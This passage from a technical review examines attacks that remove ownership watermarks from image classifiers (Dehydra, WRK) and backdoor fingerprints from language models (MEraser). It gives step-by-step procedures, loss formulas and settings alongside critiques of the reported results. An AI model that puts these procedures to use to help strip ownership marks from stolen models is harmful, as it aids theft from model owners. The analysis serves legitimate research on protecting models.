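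To separate them, the thief looks at the layer before the output and gives each neuron a score, its mean activation over the recovered images divided by the standard deviation. The neurons with the highest scores are the ones that respond most consistently, and they mainly reflect ordinary members of the class. The thief adds up each image's activation on these neurons. The 125 images with the highest totals become stand-ins for normal data, and the other 125 become stand-ins for triggers. (Anyone reimplementing this should know that the text selects the top 5% of neurons, while the printed algorithm with its listed setting would select 95%.)

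For a watermark with a single preset class $s$, fine-tuning now minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in X_{\text{aux}}} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{\hat x \in B_{\text{nor}}} \ell(f_\theta(\hat x), s) + \sum_{\hat x \in B_{\text{wmk}}} \ell(f_\theta(\hat x), r),$$

where $B_{\text{nor}}$ and $B_{\text{wmk}}$ are the two sets of stand-ins and $r$ is a random class other than $s$. The middle sum preserves ordinary performance using only images that came out of the model. A thief with no data can therefore drop the first sum and still have something to hold accuracy in place.

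It is surprising that this works, since the normal stand-ins represent only one of a CIFAR-10 model's ten classes. The short training probably explains it. Ten passes over 250 images in batches of 128 take about 20 steps, and the learning rate is only 0.003.

The data-free attack covers the five schemes with a single preset class. In the other five, the triggers have many labels and share more neurons with ordinary images. Normal stand-ins would then contain some of the watermark, and training on them would help preserve it. Lu and colleagues leave them out for these schemes, so only the thief's own images protect accuracy. (They count a scheme with a nearly invisible logo among these five, although their description gives all its triggers the same label.)

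### Results on CIFAR-10

Lu and colleagues tested ten schemes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a different network for each dataset. In the in-distribution setting, the thief has 1,000 correctly labelled images, or 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. In the transfer setting, the thief has 2,000 unlabelled images from another dataset and labels them with the stolen model. In the data-free setting, the thief has no images.

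They report retention on a rescaled score. Let $x$ be the plain retention and $\theta$ a threshold estimated from 20 unmarked models. The score is

$$S = \frac{0.5\,x + 0.5 - \theta}{1 - \theta},$$

or zero if this is negative. A score of 50% means that retention is exactly at the threshold, and anything lower counts as removal. The scores can look alarmingly high to a thief. For the content watermark on CIFAR-10, a score of 44% means that not a single trigger worked. The table undoes the rescaling and gives clean accuracy followed by plain retention.

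| Trigger | Accuracy before | In-distribution | Transfer | Data-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 93.8% | 93.1%, 3% | 92.5%, 5% | 89.8%, 3% |
| Noise | 94.1% | 93.1%, 0% | 92.3%, 0% | 88.6%, 0% |
| Unrelated images, one label | 93.7% | 92.7%, 0% | 92.7%, 6% | 88.8%, 2% |
| Altered pixels, one label | 93.3% | 91.4%, 6% | 90.1%, 15% | 90.0%, 3% |
| Entangled | 94.0% | 93.3%, 0% | 92.6%, 4% | 90.7%, 1% |
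| Abstract images (Adi) | 93.9% | 86.0%, 13% | 80.4%, 31% | – |
| Slightly perturbed images | 93.0% | 88.1%, 12% | 86.2%, 17% | – |
| Ordinary images, wrong labels | 92.9% | 88.2%, 7% | 83.5%, 13% | – |
| Nearly invisible logo | 91.2% | 90.1%, 8% | 88.8%, 9% | – |
| Altered pixels, many labels | 94.0% | 88.5%, 9% | 87.0%, 13% | – |

The attack works best on the first five schemes, which have a single preset class. It removed these watermarks in every case, and the model lost at most two points of accuracy when the thief had 1,000 labelled images and 3.3 to 5.5 points when the thief had no data. For the watermark with altered pixels and one label, the owner had used 500 triggers and the thief unlearned only 125 stand-ins, so the removal must have generalised beyond those particular images.

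The Adi watermark was the hardest to remove. Removing it lowered accuracy by almost eight points even in the in-distribution setting, and nearly a third of its triggers still worked when the images came from another dataset. Lu and colleagues suggest that such images activate some of the same neurons as the abstract trigger pictures, so fine-tuning on them preserves part of the watermark.

They also ran six rival attacks: pruning, Fine-Pruning, fine-tuning at REFIT's high learning rate, fine-tuning with a strong weight penalty, laundering, and a method that trains on extra images meant to distract the network from the watermark. They count an attack as successful if watermark retention falls below the threshold and the network keeps at least 90% of its original accuracy. In the in-distribution setting on CIFAR-10, no rival succeeded against more than two of the ten schemes. Pruning, the only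 rival that needs no data, succeeded against one of the five schemes in the data-free setting.

Some of these competing attacks did better in the papers that introduced them. Laundering left 76% of the noise triggers working here, but only 0.5% in Aiken and colleagues' own test, which used a different network. REFIT had at least ten times more labelled data in Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments than it had here. The comparison is fair for a thief with 1,000 images, but it doesn't show how well each attack can work.

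### The headline and the weaker results

Lu and colleagues' main claim is that Dehydra removes the watermarks it covers while preserving at least 90% of the stolen model's accuracy. This is true of the in-distribution results on CIFAR-10. They describe the results on the other two datasets as similar, but the detailed figures don't support that when judged by their own success test. The table counts the schemes that pass the test.

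| Dataset | In-distribution | Transfer | Data-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 5 |

(Lu and colleagues count nine successes for the transfer setting on CIFAR-10. One of them, the scheme with wrongly labelled ordinary images, kept 89.9% of its accuracy and so just misses.)

Several of the removals failed only narrowly. An unmarked CIFAR-100 model almost never gives the preset labels, so the thresholds for CIFAR-100 are very low. Removal of the noise watermark failed the in-distribution test because two of the 100 triggers (2%) still worked, and the threshold was 1.5%.

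In the in-distribution setting on CIFAR-100, the Adi watermark's retention was 22%, well above the 1.8% threshold, and accuracy fell from 75.6% to 64.8%. With a hundred classes and random labels, an owner could present 22 matches out of 100 as strong evidence. In the transfer setting, the same model's accuracy fell to 55.1%. Without data, the unrelated-images watermark's retention was 20%, and accuracy fell from 75.9% to 61.1%.

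None of the five schemes with many labels passed on CIFAR-100 in either setting. As with REFIT, a harder task makes removal more difficult, and Dehydra also has to recover and unlearn images from ten times as many classes as on CIFAR-10.

### Compared with extraction

Lu and colleagues also compared Dehydra with ordinary model extraction and with a combined attack from Lukas and colleagues. With 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the models produced by those two attacks were less than 50% accurate, while Dehydra kept accuracy at 88% to 93%. With a third of the images, ordinary extraction reached 82% to 87% and Dehydra 93% to 94%. Extraction is still useful to a thief who can only query the model, because Dehydra needs the weights.

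Giving Dehydra more data made the resulting model more accurate but didn't always improve watermark removal. For the scheme with slightly perturbed images, going from 2% to 33% of the training set raised accuracy from 88.1% to 92.8%, but it also raised watermark retention from 12% to 22%, just enough for the owner to detect the watermark.

### What an owner can do about it

Lu and colleagues tried three defences, one against each part of the attack. One makes inversion harder by training the model with differential privacy, which adds noise to the gradients so that the model reveals less about individual training examples. With the strongest noise, all the content triggers still worked after the attack. But the model's accuracy was only 57% even before the attack, which few owners would accept.

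An owner whose triggers have many labels can add decoys that all share one label, hoping that the thief will mistake the watermark for the single-label kind. With 200 decoys, the Adi watermark's retention was 93%, and the model's starting accuracy was 89.4% instead of 93.9%. A cautious thief with some data can skip the detection step and always assume many labels. In the researchers' CIFAR-10 tests, that assumption reduced accuracy by only two or three points when it was wrong.

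The third defence is to use a larger trigger set, which makes the recovered images harder to split. Increasing the set from 100 to 5,000 triggers raised retention after the attack to 25% for the content watermark and 61% for the entangled one, but lowered accuracy before the attack by about five points. Lu and colleagues reply that a thief with some images can skip the splitting step, but they report no test of this.

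### A later test with a different network

The researchers behind *SEW* ran Dehydra again in 2026, on CIFAR-10 with a VGG16 network instead of ResNet-18. The two teams overlap, so this isn't an independent replication. Most of the earlier results held up. The content, noise, unrelated-image and entangled watermarks all fell below 5% retention, and the Adi watermark fell to 15%. (Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, argue that inversion largely fails against entangled watermarks because their triggers are so varied, but Dehydra was not among the eight older methods they tested.)

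Two schemes gave the opposite result. The watermark made of wrongly labelled ordinary images kept 89% retention, and the one with altered pixels and many labels kept 93%. Lu and colleagues had reduced them to 7% and 9%. *SEW* attributes the first scheme's survival to its embedding method, which exaggerates the differences between large and small weights, but the same method hadn't protected it on ResNet-18. Another possibility is that both schemes, which use many labels, were wrongly detected as using a single label. Lu and colleagues saw retention of around 90% when they deliberately treated many-label watermarks that way. If so, the fixed detection threshold may not carry over from one network to another, and a thief without the triggers couldn't use them to notice the mistake.

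*SEW*'s watermark is designed to resist this kind of attack by being specific to the exact trigger. The owner trains the network to give the preset label to that trigger and the true label to slightly noisy versions of it. An approximate reconstruction should then fail to activate the watermark, so unlearning the reconstruction should do the watermark little harm. After Dehydra, watermark retention was 99% on CIFAR-10, 91% on CIFAR-100 and 99% on TinyImageNet. Without the noisy examples in training, it was 3%, 15% and 30%.

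Those comparisons are good evidence that the noisy examples help, but the reason is less clear. *SEW* measures specificity by how much random noise a trigger can tolerate before it stops working. An existing scheme with invisible triggers that vary from image to image was almost as specific on CIFAR-10, with a noise limit of 0.037 against SEW's 0.036, yet Dehydra still reduced that scheme's watermark to 4%.

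## Watermarks tied to the main task, and an attack on them

Many removal attacks work because a watermark is partly separate from the main task. A copy trained on the network's answers to ordinary queries doesn't learn the watermark, and a thief can damage the watermark while training on ordinary images to maintain accuracy. Some owners therefore train the network to represent triggers and ordinary images with the same internal features, which researchers call entanglement. A copy that learns the main task should then learn the watermark too, and removing the watermark should reduce accuracy.

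### A watermark small enough to write out

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer 1 if their sum is above 1, and 0 otherwise. The owner adds a watermark: the answer should also be 1 when $x_2 = -1$, which never happens in ordinary use. With $R(x) = \max(0, x)$, the network computes

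$$R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 1$$

and answers 1 if the result is positive. For ordinary inputs this simplifies to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, as it should. At $x_2 = -1$ it equals $x_1$, so the watermark works.

A thief who queries only ordinary inputs ends up with roughly $0.96R(x_1) + 1.08R(x_2) - 1$. This nearly matches the original on ordinary inputs, but at $x_2 = -1$ it is at most $-0.04$, so the copy answers 0. The watermark disappeared even though the original used the term $R(x_2 + 2)$ for both tasks, so sharing a neuron between the tasks is not enough to preserve the watermark.

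### EWE and MEA-Defender

Jia and colleagues' scheme, Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE), mixes marked images with ordinary images of the preset class inside the network. Let $h_i$ be the features of image $i$ at some layer and $g_i$ its group, either marked or ordinary. EWE measures the mixing with

$$S = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; g_j = g_i} e^{-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\lVert h_i - h_k\rVert^2/T}}.$$

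If an image's near neighbours all belong to its own group, the fraction is close to 1 and contributes almost nothing to $S$. If the groups overlap, the fraction falls and $S$ rises. The constant $T$ sets how near a neighbour must be to count. The owner subtracts a multiple of $S$, summed over the layers, from the training loss, so more overlap lowers the loss.

Jia and colleagues argue that a thief can't remove a watermark tied to the main task without hurting performance on that task. In their tests on two datasets, pruning an extracted copy until watermark retention fell below 20% lowered accuracy by more than 40 percentage points.

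*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) builds its triggers from ordinary content. The owner combines an airplane and a car in one picture, for example by cropping and pasting, and labels it "bird". One part of the loss pulls the model's output for this picture towards its outputs for airplanes and cars, while another part trains it to answer "bird". The two parts conflict, so an algorithm rebalances them during training. The owner also trains the model on airplanes and cars combined in other ways, labeled as either "airplane" or "car", so that only the secret combination triggers the watermark.

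### How much survives extraction

Both schemes should survive extraction, but the reported retention on CIFAR-10 varies enormously.

| Test | EWE before | EWE after | MEA-Defender before | MEA-Defender after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 25.74% | 18.74% | – | – |
| Lv and colleagues | – | – | 100% | 84–98% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 99.88% | 99.3–99.7% | 96.50% | 99.1–99.2% |
| Mei and colleagues, full probabilities | 100% | 15% | – | – |
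| Mei and colleagues, top class only | 100% | 0.6% | – | – |
| Luan and colleagues, ordinary retraining | 26.88% | 36.05% | 100% | 45.40% |
| Luan and colleagues, new attack | 26.88% | 5.50% | 100% | 2.33% |

(Jia and colleagues subtract the clean-model rate from their figures.)

The choice of queries may explain part of the disagreement over EWE. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, queried the model with images from the owner's training set, whereas Xiao and colleagues also used many outside images. When Mei and colleagues used synthetic queries instead, 87.40% of the EWE watermark survived. Queries that differ from the ordinary data seem to transfer the watermark to the copied model, as they can with other backdoors. Mei and colleagues also tried to reproduce MEA-Defender with its released code, but they got lower retention than most of the published figures and left it out of their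 comparison.

*Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack* (Luan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the new attack in the last row. The thief first trains a network on unlabelled ImageNet pictures to produce useful features, without querying the stolen model. The thief then freezes these features and trains a classifier on them, using only the stolen model's top predicted class for each input. The resulting copies were slightly more accurate than the watermarked models. Entanglement is a property of the owner's features, which the thief doesn't need to reproduce.

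### Measuring entanglement

Xiao and colleagues start with a thief who extracts a model, finds that the copy also contains the watermark, and then tries to remove it. The thief has the copy's weights, even without having seen the original's.

To measure entanglement, Xiao and colleagues compare the watermark images $X_w$ with ordinary images $X$ at every layer. With $\bar h_l$ for the average features at layer $l$, their score is in practice

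$$\mathcal{RE} = \min_l \left| \frac{\bar h_l(X_w) \cdot \bar h_l(X)}{\lVert \bar h_l(X_w)\rVert \, \lVert \bar h_l(X)\rVert} \right|.$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two averages. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Because the score is the minimum across layers, it is low if even one layer separates the two kinds of image.

Two theorems are meant to justify the score. One concerns extraction from a linear model, where the outputs of the thief's copy are always weighted sums of the original model's answers. If the watermark outputs are orthogonal to all of those answers, no such sum can reproduce the watermark. The theorem covers only the case of no similarity, and doesn't show that the copy retains more of the watermark as similarity increases.

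The other theorem concerns removal from a multi-layer perceptron (a plain network of fully connected layers) with a single output. Under this theorem, a high score guarantees a large overlap between the weight changes that affect the watermark and those that affect the main task. Earlier work had linked such overlap to watermarks that are harder to remove. So even if the theorem holds, it doesn't prove that removing an entangled watermark must reduce accuracy.

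The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the contributions of different layers to the overlap can't cancel out. That is true when the two inputs are identical, but in a deep network it can fail when one is a watermark image and the other is an ordinary image.

The experiments are better evidence. Across seven watermarks and malicious backdoors, Xiao and colleagues found that copies retained more of the watermark or backdoor when its score was higher, and that retention dropped sharply below a score of about 0.3. Even a simple sticker carried over well when its score was high enough.

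### How WRK works

The removal attack WRK needs the model's weights and a small set of labelled images. On CIFAR-10, the thief has 2,500 images, 5% of the training set.

1. The thief picks some of these images and changes every pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction increases the model's error.
2. The thief gives each changed image a random label.
3. The thief replaces the network's last layer with fresh weights.
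4. The thief fine-tunes the whole network on the original images, with their correct labels, and the changed images, with their random ones.

During fine-tuning, the thief minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \alpha \,\langle \theta^L, \theta^L_{\text{old}} \rangle,$$

where $D$ contains both kinds of image, $\theta^L$ is the new last layer and $\theta^L_{\text{old}}$ the original one. The second term grows when the new layer points in the same direction as the old one. Its gradient is simply $\alpha\theta^L_{\text{old}}$, so every step pushes the layer a little away from its old weights. The earlier layers then have to adapt as well, which should help to separate the watermark from the main task.

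The thief doesn't know what the trigger looks like, but knows that owners usually make one by changing an ordinary image and giving it a new label. The model's output must switch somewhere between the two images, so there must be a decision boundary fairly close to the ordinary data. WRK pushes ordinary images far across any nearby boundaries and gives them random labels. Training on these images teaches the network not to assign the surrounding region to any particular class, while training on the correctly labelled originals preserves its predictions on ordinary images.

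Perturbing an image in the direction that most increases the error probably reaches the watermark, because the owner has trained the network to change its answer there, whereas a random direction might easily miss it. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *MarkErase* that models with entangled watermarks tend to put perturbed images into the preset class. Their attack uses this tendency to extract a copy of the model with watermark retention close to zero.

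The size of the change also matters. Ordinary adversarial training, a method for making networks robust, uses small changes and keeps the correct labels, and it left MEA-Defender's retention at 81.44%. WRK uses an $\epsilon$ of about 1.5 on normalised images, which is roughly a third of the full brightness range under the usual scaling.

### WRK against eight earlier methods

Xiao and colleagues compared WRK with eight earlier removal methods, including Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning. Besides EWE and MEA-Defender, they tested the methods on Blend, a backdoor that overlays a faint pattern, and a margin-based watermark with only ten triggers. The table shows retention in the original CIFAR-10 models and the best result from any of the eight earlier methods.

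| Watermark | Before | Best earlier method | WRK | Clean-model rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 99.88% | 12.65% | 8.75% | 17.53% |
| MEA-Defender | 96.50% | 6.78% | 7.64% | 0.96% |
| Blend | 99.95% | 2.22% | 9.80% | 1.53% |
| Margin-based | 100% | 0% | 4% | 10% |

The EWE result most undermines the idea of entanglement. WRK reportedly reduced watermark retention by 91.25 points while lowering accuracy by 0.54 points, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that removal must harm the main task. That argument holds if the thief has to destroy the features shared by the watermark and the main task, as in pruning. WRK probably leaves most of those features usable and changes which class the network assigns to marked images.

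WRK doesn't bring MEA-Defender or Blend below their clean-model rates, although Xiao and colleagues write that it does so for every watermark. An owner who sent a thousand MEA-Defender triggers would get about 76 matches from the cleaned model and 10 from an unmarked one. The difference is statistically clear, even though the cleaned model's 7.64% match rate is far below the 30% that Lv and colleagues require to claim ownership.

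They also overstate the failure of the older methods, since for three of the four watermarks one of the eight did better than WRK. WRK's advantage is its consistency, which matters because a thief who doesn't know the watermark can't pick the best method for it. Neural Cleanse did best against Blend but detected nothing suspicious in the EWE model, and the method that did best against EWE left Blend at 77.96%. The comparison also left out Dehydra, which had already removed an entangled watermark from CIFAR-10 models without any data.

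WRK's lead was clearer on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. It reduced EWE to 10.55% while lowering accuracy by about two points, and none of the eight other attacks got EWE below 69%. WRK also worked on extracted copies of CIFAR-10 models, where it reduced EWE to 5.88% and MEA-Defender to 4.76%.

The boundary argument doesn't explain all of these results. Against MEA-Defender on CIFAR-10, the perturbed images alone left retention at 72.15%, while the changes to the last layer alone reduced it to 6.78%. WRK takes its last-layer changes from feature shift tuning, an existing method that was one of the eight. Against Blend, WRK needed both parts, because each alone left retention above 45%.

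A thief without the triggers would also have no obvious way to find good values for WRK's $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$. Xiao and colleagues varied both and described WRK as moderately sensitive to them. The two labels appear to be swapped in their results, since the values don't match the ones they give for the main experiments. If they are, one setting worked well against both watermarks, but cutting $\alpha$ from 0.03 to 0.01 at an $\epsilon$ of 1.5 raised EWE's retention from 8% to 91% and MEA-Defender's from 8% to 75%. Accuracy changed by less than a point in both cases.

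### An artificial class instead of a mark

Xiao and colleagues then designed a watermark that WRK should find harder to remove. For a class-feature watermark on CIFAR-10, the owner takes 150 pictures from ten CIFAR-100 classes that don't occur in CIFAR-10 and gives them all the same label. The pictures form an artificial class, although they share a label with a real one. No trigger is an altered version of an ordinary image, so there is no boundary between the two for WRK to disturb. (Nobody can stamp such a trigger onto a road sign either, which may matter for security.)

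This resembles the older method of labelling handwritten 1s as airplanes, but the variety matters because an unmarked model is less likely to put pictures of ten different things in one class.

After ordinary training, the owner fine-tunes the model with two additional aims. One is to raise the cosine similarity between watermark and ordinary images, layer by layer, so that the watermark survives extraction. The other is to keep the watermark images close together when somebody retrains the model. For this the owner minimises

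$$\frac{1}{N_w^2}\sum_{i,j} \big| (h(x_i) - h(x_j))\,V \big|,$$

where $N_w$ is the number of watermark images, $h(x)$ contains an image's features just before the output layer and $V$ contains the main directions in which the features of ordinary images vary. Retraining on ordinary data moves features mostly along these directions. If the watermark images hardly differ along them, they should move together.

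The watermark images might all move to the wrong class during removal. Xiao and colleagues therefore count two labels at verification, the preset one and a second one to which many of the images shift. They call the sum of the two counts label clustering.

### What the 70% figure measures

Xiao and colleagues report that at least 70.15% of the watermark survives extraction followed by WRK, but the lowest value in their detailed results is 64.67%. The 70.15% figure measures label clustering, so it isn't comparable with the retention figures for other schemes. The table gives both measures for copies after WRK, with ranges covering two extraction attacks.

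| Task | Preset label only | Both labels | Both labels, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.60% | 74.67–79.33% | 12.00% |
| CIFAR-20 | 56.00% | 64.67–70.67% | 6.67% |
| ImageNette | 61.33% | 73.33–76.67% | 11.35% |
| DBPedia (text) | 73.45% | 80.64–88.72% | 15.39% |
| Speech Commands | 70.12% | 79.35–82.12% | 8.66% |

The owner still has strong evidence under the stricter measure. Entangled watermarks did much worse, even when Xiao and colleagues gave them the benefit of a second label too. In copies after WRK, EWE reached 22.34% and MEA-Defender 15.52%. Accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points, except on ImageNette, where it fell by 2.7.

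Counting a second label is fair only if the owner names it in advance. An owner who first sees how the model classifies the images can always pick the most common predicted class, which would also raise an unmarked model's score. Xiao and colleagues give a rule that predicts the label from the directions in which each class's features vary, and its predictions matched their experiments.

The watermark seems to survive in extracted copies mostly because of the similarity training. On CIFAR-10, similarity training alone raised label clustering in the copies from 70% to 94%, and adding the second aim left it at 94%. The second aim did make the watermark images cluster more tightly, but an owner who sees only labels can't observe that directly.

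### Has anyone attacked the new scheme on its own terms?

WRK targets the boundary between an ordinary image and its marked version. Class-feature watermarks have no such boundary, so surviving WRK is a rather weak test of the new scheme. Xiao and colleagues also ran nine other removal methods on CIFAR-10, and several did more damage to the extracted copy than WRK. Neural Cleanse, for example, left label clustering at 72.67%, compared with 79.33% for WRK. When the thief planted a rival watermark in the model, the owner's watermark stayed above 92%.

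None of these methods was designed for a watermark made of varied outside images. A thief who knew the design could collect many such images, give them random labels and add them to the fine-tuning data, much as the adaptive attackers in Lee and colleagues' study did with imitation triggers. The thief could also try Dehydra, because it worked best against watermarks with a single preset label.

As of December 2026, no published attack appears to target class-feature watermarks specifically, and the 2026 comparisons by Luan and colleagues and Mei and colleagues don't include them. Testing of Mei and colleagues' own scheme is also limited. In this scheme, the owner simulates a theft during training and adjusts the model until the simulated copy keeps the watermark. On CIFAR-10, real copies retained 97.56% when the thief had only top-class answers and 99.87% when the thief had full probabilities.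 But Mei and colleagues tested removal on copies trained on full probabilities, and tried only a second extraction, pruning and storing the weights at lower precision, which are much gentler than WRK or fine-tuning at a high learning rate.

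## Erasing backdoor fingerprints from language models

Owners can plant the same kind of backdoor in a language model, so that a secret prompt produces a preset reply. Researchers usually call this a fingerprint, because for language models "watermark" tends to mean a hidden signal in the generated text. *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that such fingerprints are backdoor-based watermarks and describes a way to erase them with fewer than 1,000 training examples.

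### A secret prompt and a preset reply

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a scheme that later attacks often target. The owner writes ten secret prompts, each containing a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names or random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and pairs them all with the same reply, the Japanese word for "hedgehog". The owner adds five ordinary instructions for every secret prompt, to preserve the model's normal behaviour, and trains the model on all 60 examples. Training takes under a minute for a model with 13 billion parameters.

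Users routinely adapt published models to their own data, so a fingerprint has to survive a lot of training even when nobody is trying to remove it. The researchers fine-tuned their models on public sets of 15,000 to 73,000 instructions or conversations. When only the word "FINGERPRINT" accompanied the jumble, retention (which these papers call the fingerprint success rate) fell to between 32% and 44% in ten of eleven models. With a more natural prompt, which asks an assistant to decrypt the jumble, retention stayed at 100% in eleven of twelve tests and was 75% in the other.

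Many users train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + AB,$$

where $A$ has only a few columns and $B$ only a few rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 16, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

In another version of the scheme, the owner trains a private adapter together with the model's embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), then publishes the model without the adapter. This fingerprint survived completely in all eleven models, but checking it requires white-box access because the owner must combine the suspect model's embeddings with the private adapter and the other weights of the published model. The check doesn't use the suspect model's other weights, so fine-tuning them can't make it fail. A thief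 who deliberately changed the embeddings would be a harder test.

### What changes when the output is text

Unlike a classifier, a language model doesn't choose from a short list of classes, so a clean model almost never gives the fingerprint's odd reply. Ten prompts can therefore be strong evidence of ownership. The lack of a list also makes the fingerprint harder for a thief to remove, because laundering and Dehydra both search one class at a time.

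A defender may still be able to find the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents a method for models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. After identifying the trigger, the defender uses it to retrain the model on its own answers to 512 unlabelled prompts. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%. The experiments tested malicious backdoors, not ownership fingerprints.

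Thieves can also merge models. If $B$ is a base model and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are two models that people fine-tuned from it, one common method computes

$$B + \omega_1(E_1 - B) + \omega_2(E_2 - B).$$

With $\omega_1 = 0.5$, merging halves the weight change that planted a fingerprint in $E_1$. The merged model may still be useful, because it also includes half of the weight change that $E_2$ learned.

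### Breaking the link with wrong answers

Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a fingerprint in place because, as with image watermarks, the gradients are small. MEraser uses deliberately wrong examples to make them larger:

1. **Erase.** The thief takes 300 examples from Guanaco, a multilingual set of prompts and replies, and shuffles them so that each prompt has an unrelated reply. The thief then trains the fingerprinted model on them.
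2. **Recover.** The thief trains the model on 600 Guanaco examples with their proper replies.

Both steps use LoRA on two groups of weights in the attention layers. The thief doesn't need to know the secret prompts or the preset reply.

The approach comes from SEAM, a 2023 defence for classifiers by Zhu and colleagues. SEAM trains a network on random labels until it forgets both its main task and the backdoor, then restores the main task with clean data. Language models are hard to restore after forgetting that much, so Zhang and colleagues try to limit the damage. They borrow SEAM's estimate of how far new training changes a model's answers to inputs $X$:

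$$\Delta(X) = \Big\lVert \varphi(X)\varphi(X_F)^\top \big[\varphi(X_F)\varphi(X_F)^\top + \lambda I\big]^{-1}\tilde y \Big\rVert_2^2, \qquad \tilde y = y - f^*(X_F).$$

$X_F$ are the new training inputs, $y$ their labels, and $f^*(X_F)$ the old model's outputs for them. The features $\varphi$ describe how the model's output for each input depends on the weights. If the new labels match the old outputs, $\tilde y$ is zero and nothing changes. Wrong labels make $\tilde y$ large, and doubling $\tilde y$ quadruples $\Delta$.

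But the formula also contains $\varphi(X)\varphi(X_F)^\top$, which measures how much the secret prompts and the training prompts have in common. If that term were zero, training on even completely wrong replies would not affect the fingerprint. The theory therefore explains why mismatched examples could work, but only experiments can show whether 300 Guanaco dialogues are close enough to a jumble of Pokémon names to erase the fingerprint.

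### What erasure cost the three base models

Zhang and colleagues tested MEraser on Llama 2, Mistral and AmberChat, each with about seven billion parameters. Besides Instructional Fingerprinting, they tested it against UTF, which builds prompts and replies from tokens that were rare in the model's training data, and HashChain, which uses a cryptographic function to choose replies to ordinary questions.

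In all nine cases, the first step of the attack reduced retention from 100% to 0%, and it stayed at 0% after the second. The table shows perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 5 corresponds to choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Model and fingerprint | Fingerprinted | After erasing | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
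| Llama 2, Instructional | 4.80 | 17.33 | 7.31 |
| Llama 2, UTF | 9.31 | 5.35 | 4.48 |
| Llama 2, HashChain | 6.71 | 5.53 | 4.65 |
| Mistral, Instructional | 4.09 | 15.85 | 6.87 |
| Mistral, UTF | 5.01 | 8.01 | 4.12 |
| Mistral, HashChain | 5.11 | 5.87 | 4.00 |
| AmberChat, Instructional | 4.26 | 25.2 | 9.10 |
| AmberChat, UTF | 7.62 | 8.08 | 5.01 |
| AmberChat, HashChain | 9.10 | 6.07 | 4.91 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the recovered models come close to the fingerprinted ones. For Instructional Fingerprinting that is too generous, since perplexity ended up 52% higher in Llama 2, 68% higher in Mistral and more than twice as high in AmberChat. (They also list a value of 4.72 for what seems to be the same recovered Llama model, so the true cost is uncertain.)

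With the other two fingerprints, the attack lowered perplexity. The researchers think that planting the fingerprint had overfitted the model and that the mismatched examples partly undid this. But on Mistral with UTF, while perplexity improved from 5.01 to 4.12, scores on five other language tests fell by 1.7 to 7.8 percentage points. Using 1,000 clean examples instead of 600 raised three of four scores by one or two points and lowered the other by one.

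The amount of erasing needed also depends on the fingerprint. Using 100 mismatched examples removed UTF entirely but left about 40% of the Instructional fingerprint, and using 200 left about 14% of the latter. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate tenfold and the number of passes from 5 to 50, using the stronger settings for the more robust fingerprint. A thief who can't tell which settings are needed could use the strongest and accept the damage to the model, as with REFIT's learning rate.

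Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested MEraser independently in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* and reached much the same conclusion. MEraser removed 90% to 100% of three kinds of fingerprint, including one with natural-looking questions and replies, but each kind needed different settings.

### Were the simpler methods really worse?

On Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues compared MEraser with other ways to remove or suppress the three fingerprints. The figures are retention afterwards.

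| Method | Instructional | UTF | HashChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 300 ordinary examples | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, 6,000 ordinary examples | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Pruning, four versions | 50–100% | 0–81% | 30–70% |
| Merging with a mathematics model, equal weights | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Token forcing | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| CleanGen | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEraser | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Token forcing and CleanGen work at inference time and do not change the weights. CleanGen compares the model's probabilities with those of a clean reference model, which a thief may not have.

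MEraser was the only method that removed all three fingerprints from the weights. But merging removed the Instructional fingerprint and left the model with a perplexity of 3.94, lower than after MEraser, and fine-tuning on 300 ordinary examples removed HashChain. A thief who merged the model and then fine-tuned it might therefore remove all three with less damage than MEraser causes. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing that combination.

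The results for the simpler methods don't generalize well to other experiments. In Fu and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning removed none of the fingerprints, including HashChain fingerprints. Merging had inconsistent effects. In one model, it removed a fingerprint completely at equal weights but not at all at other ratios.

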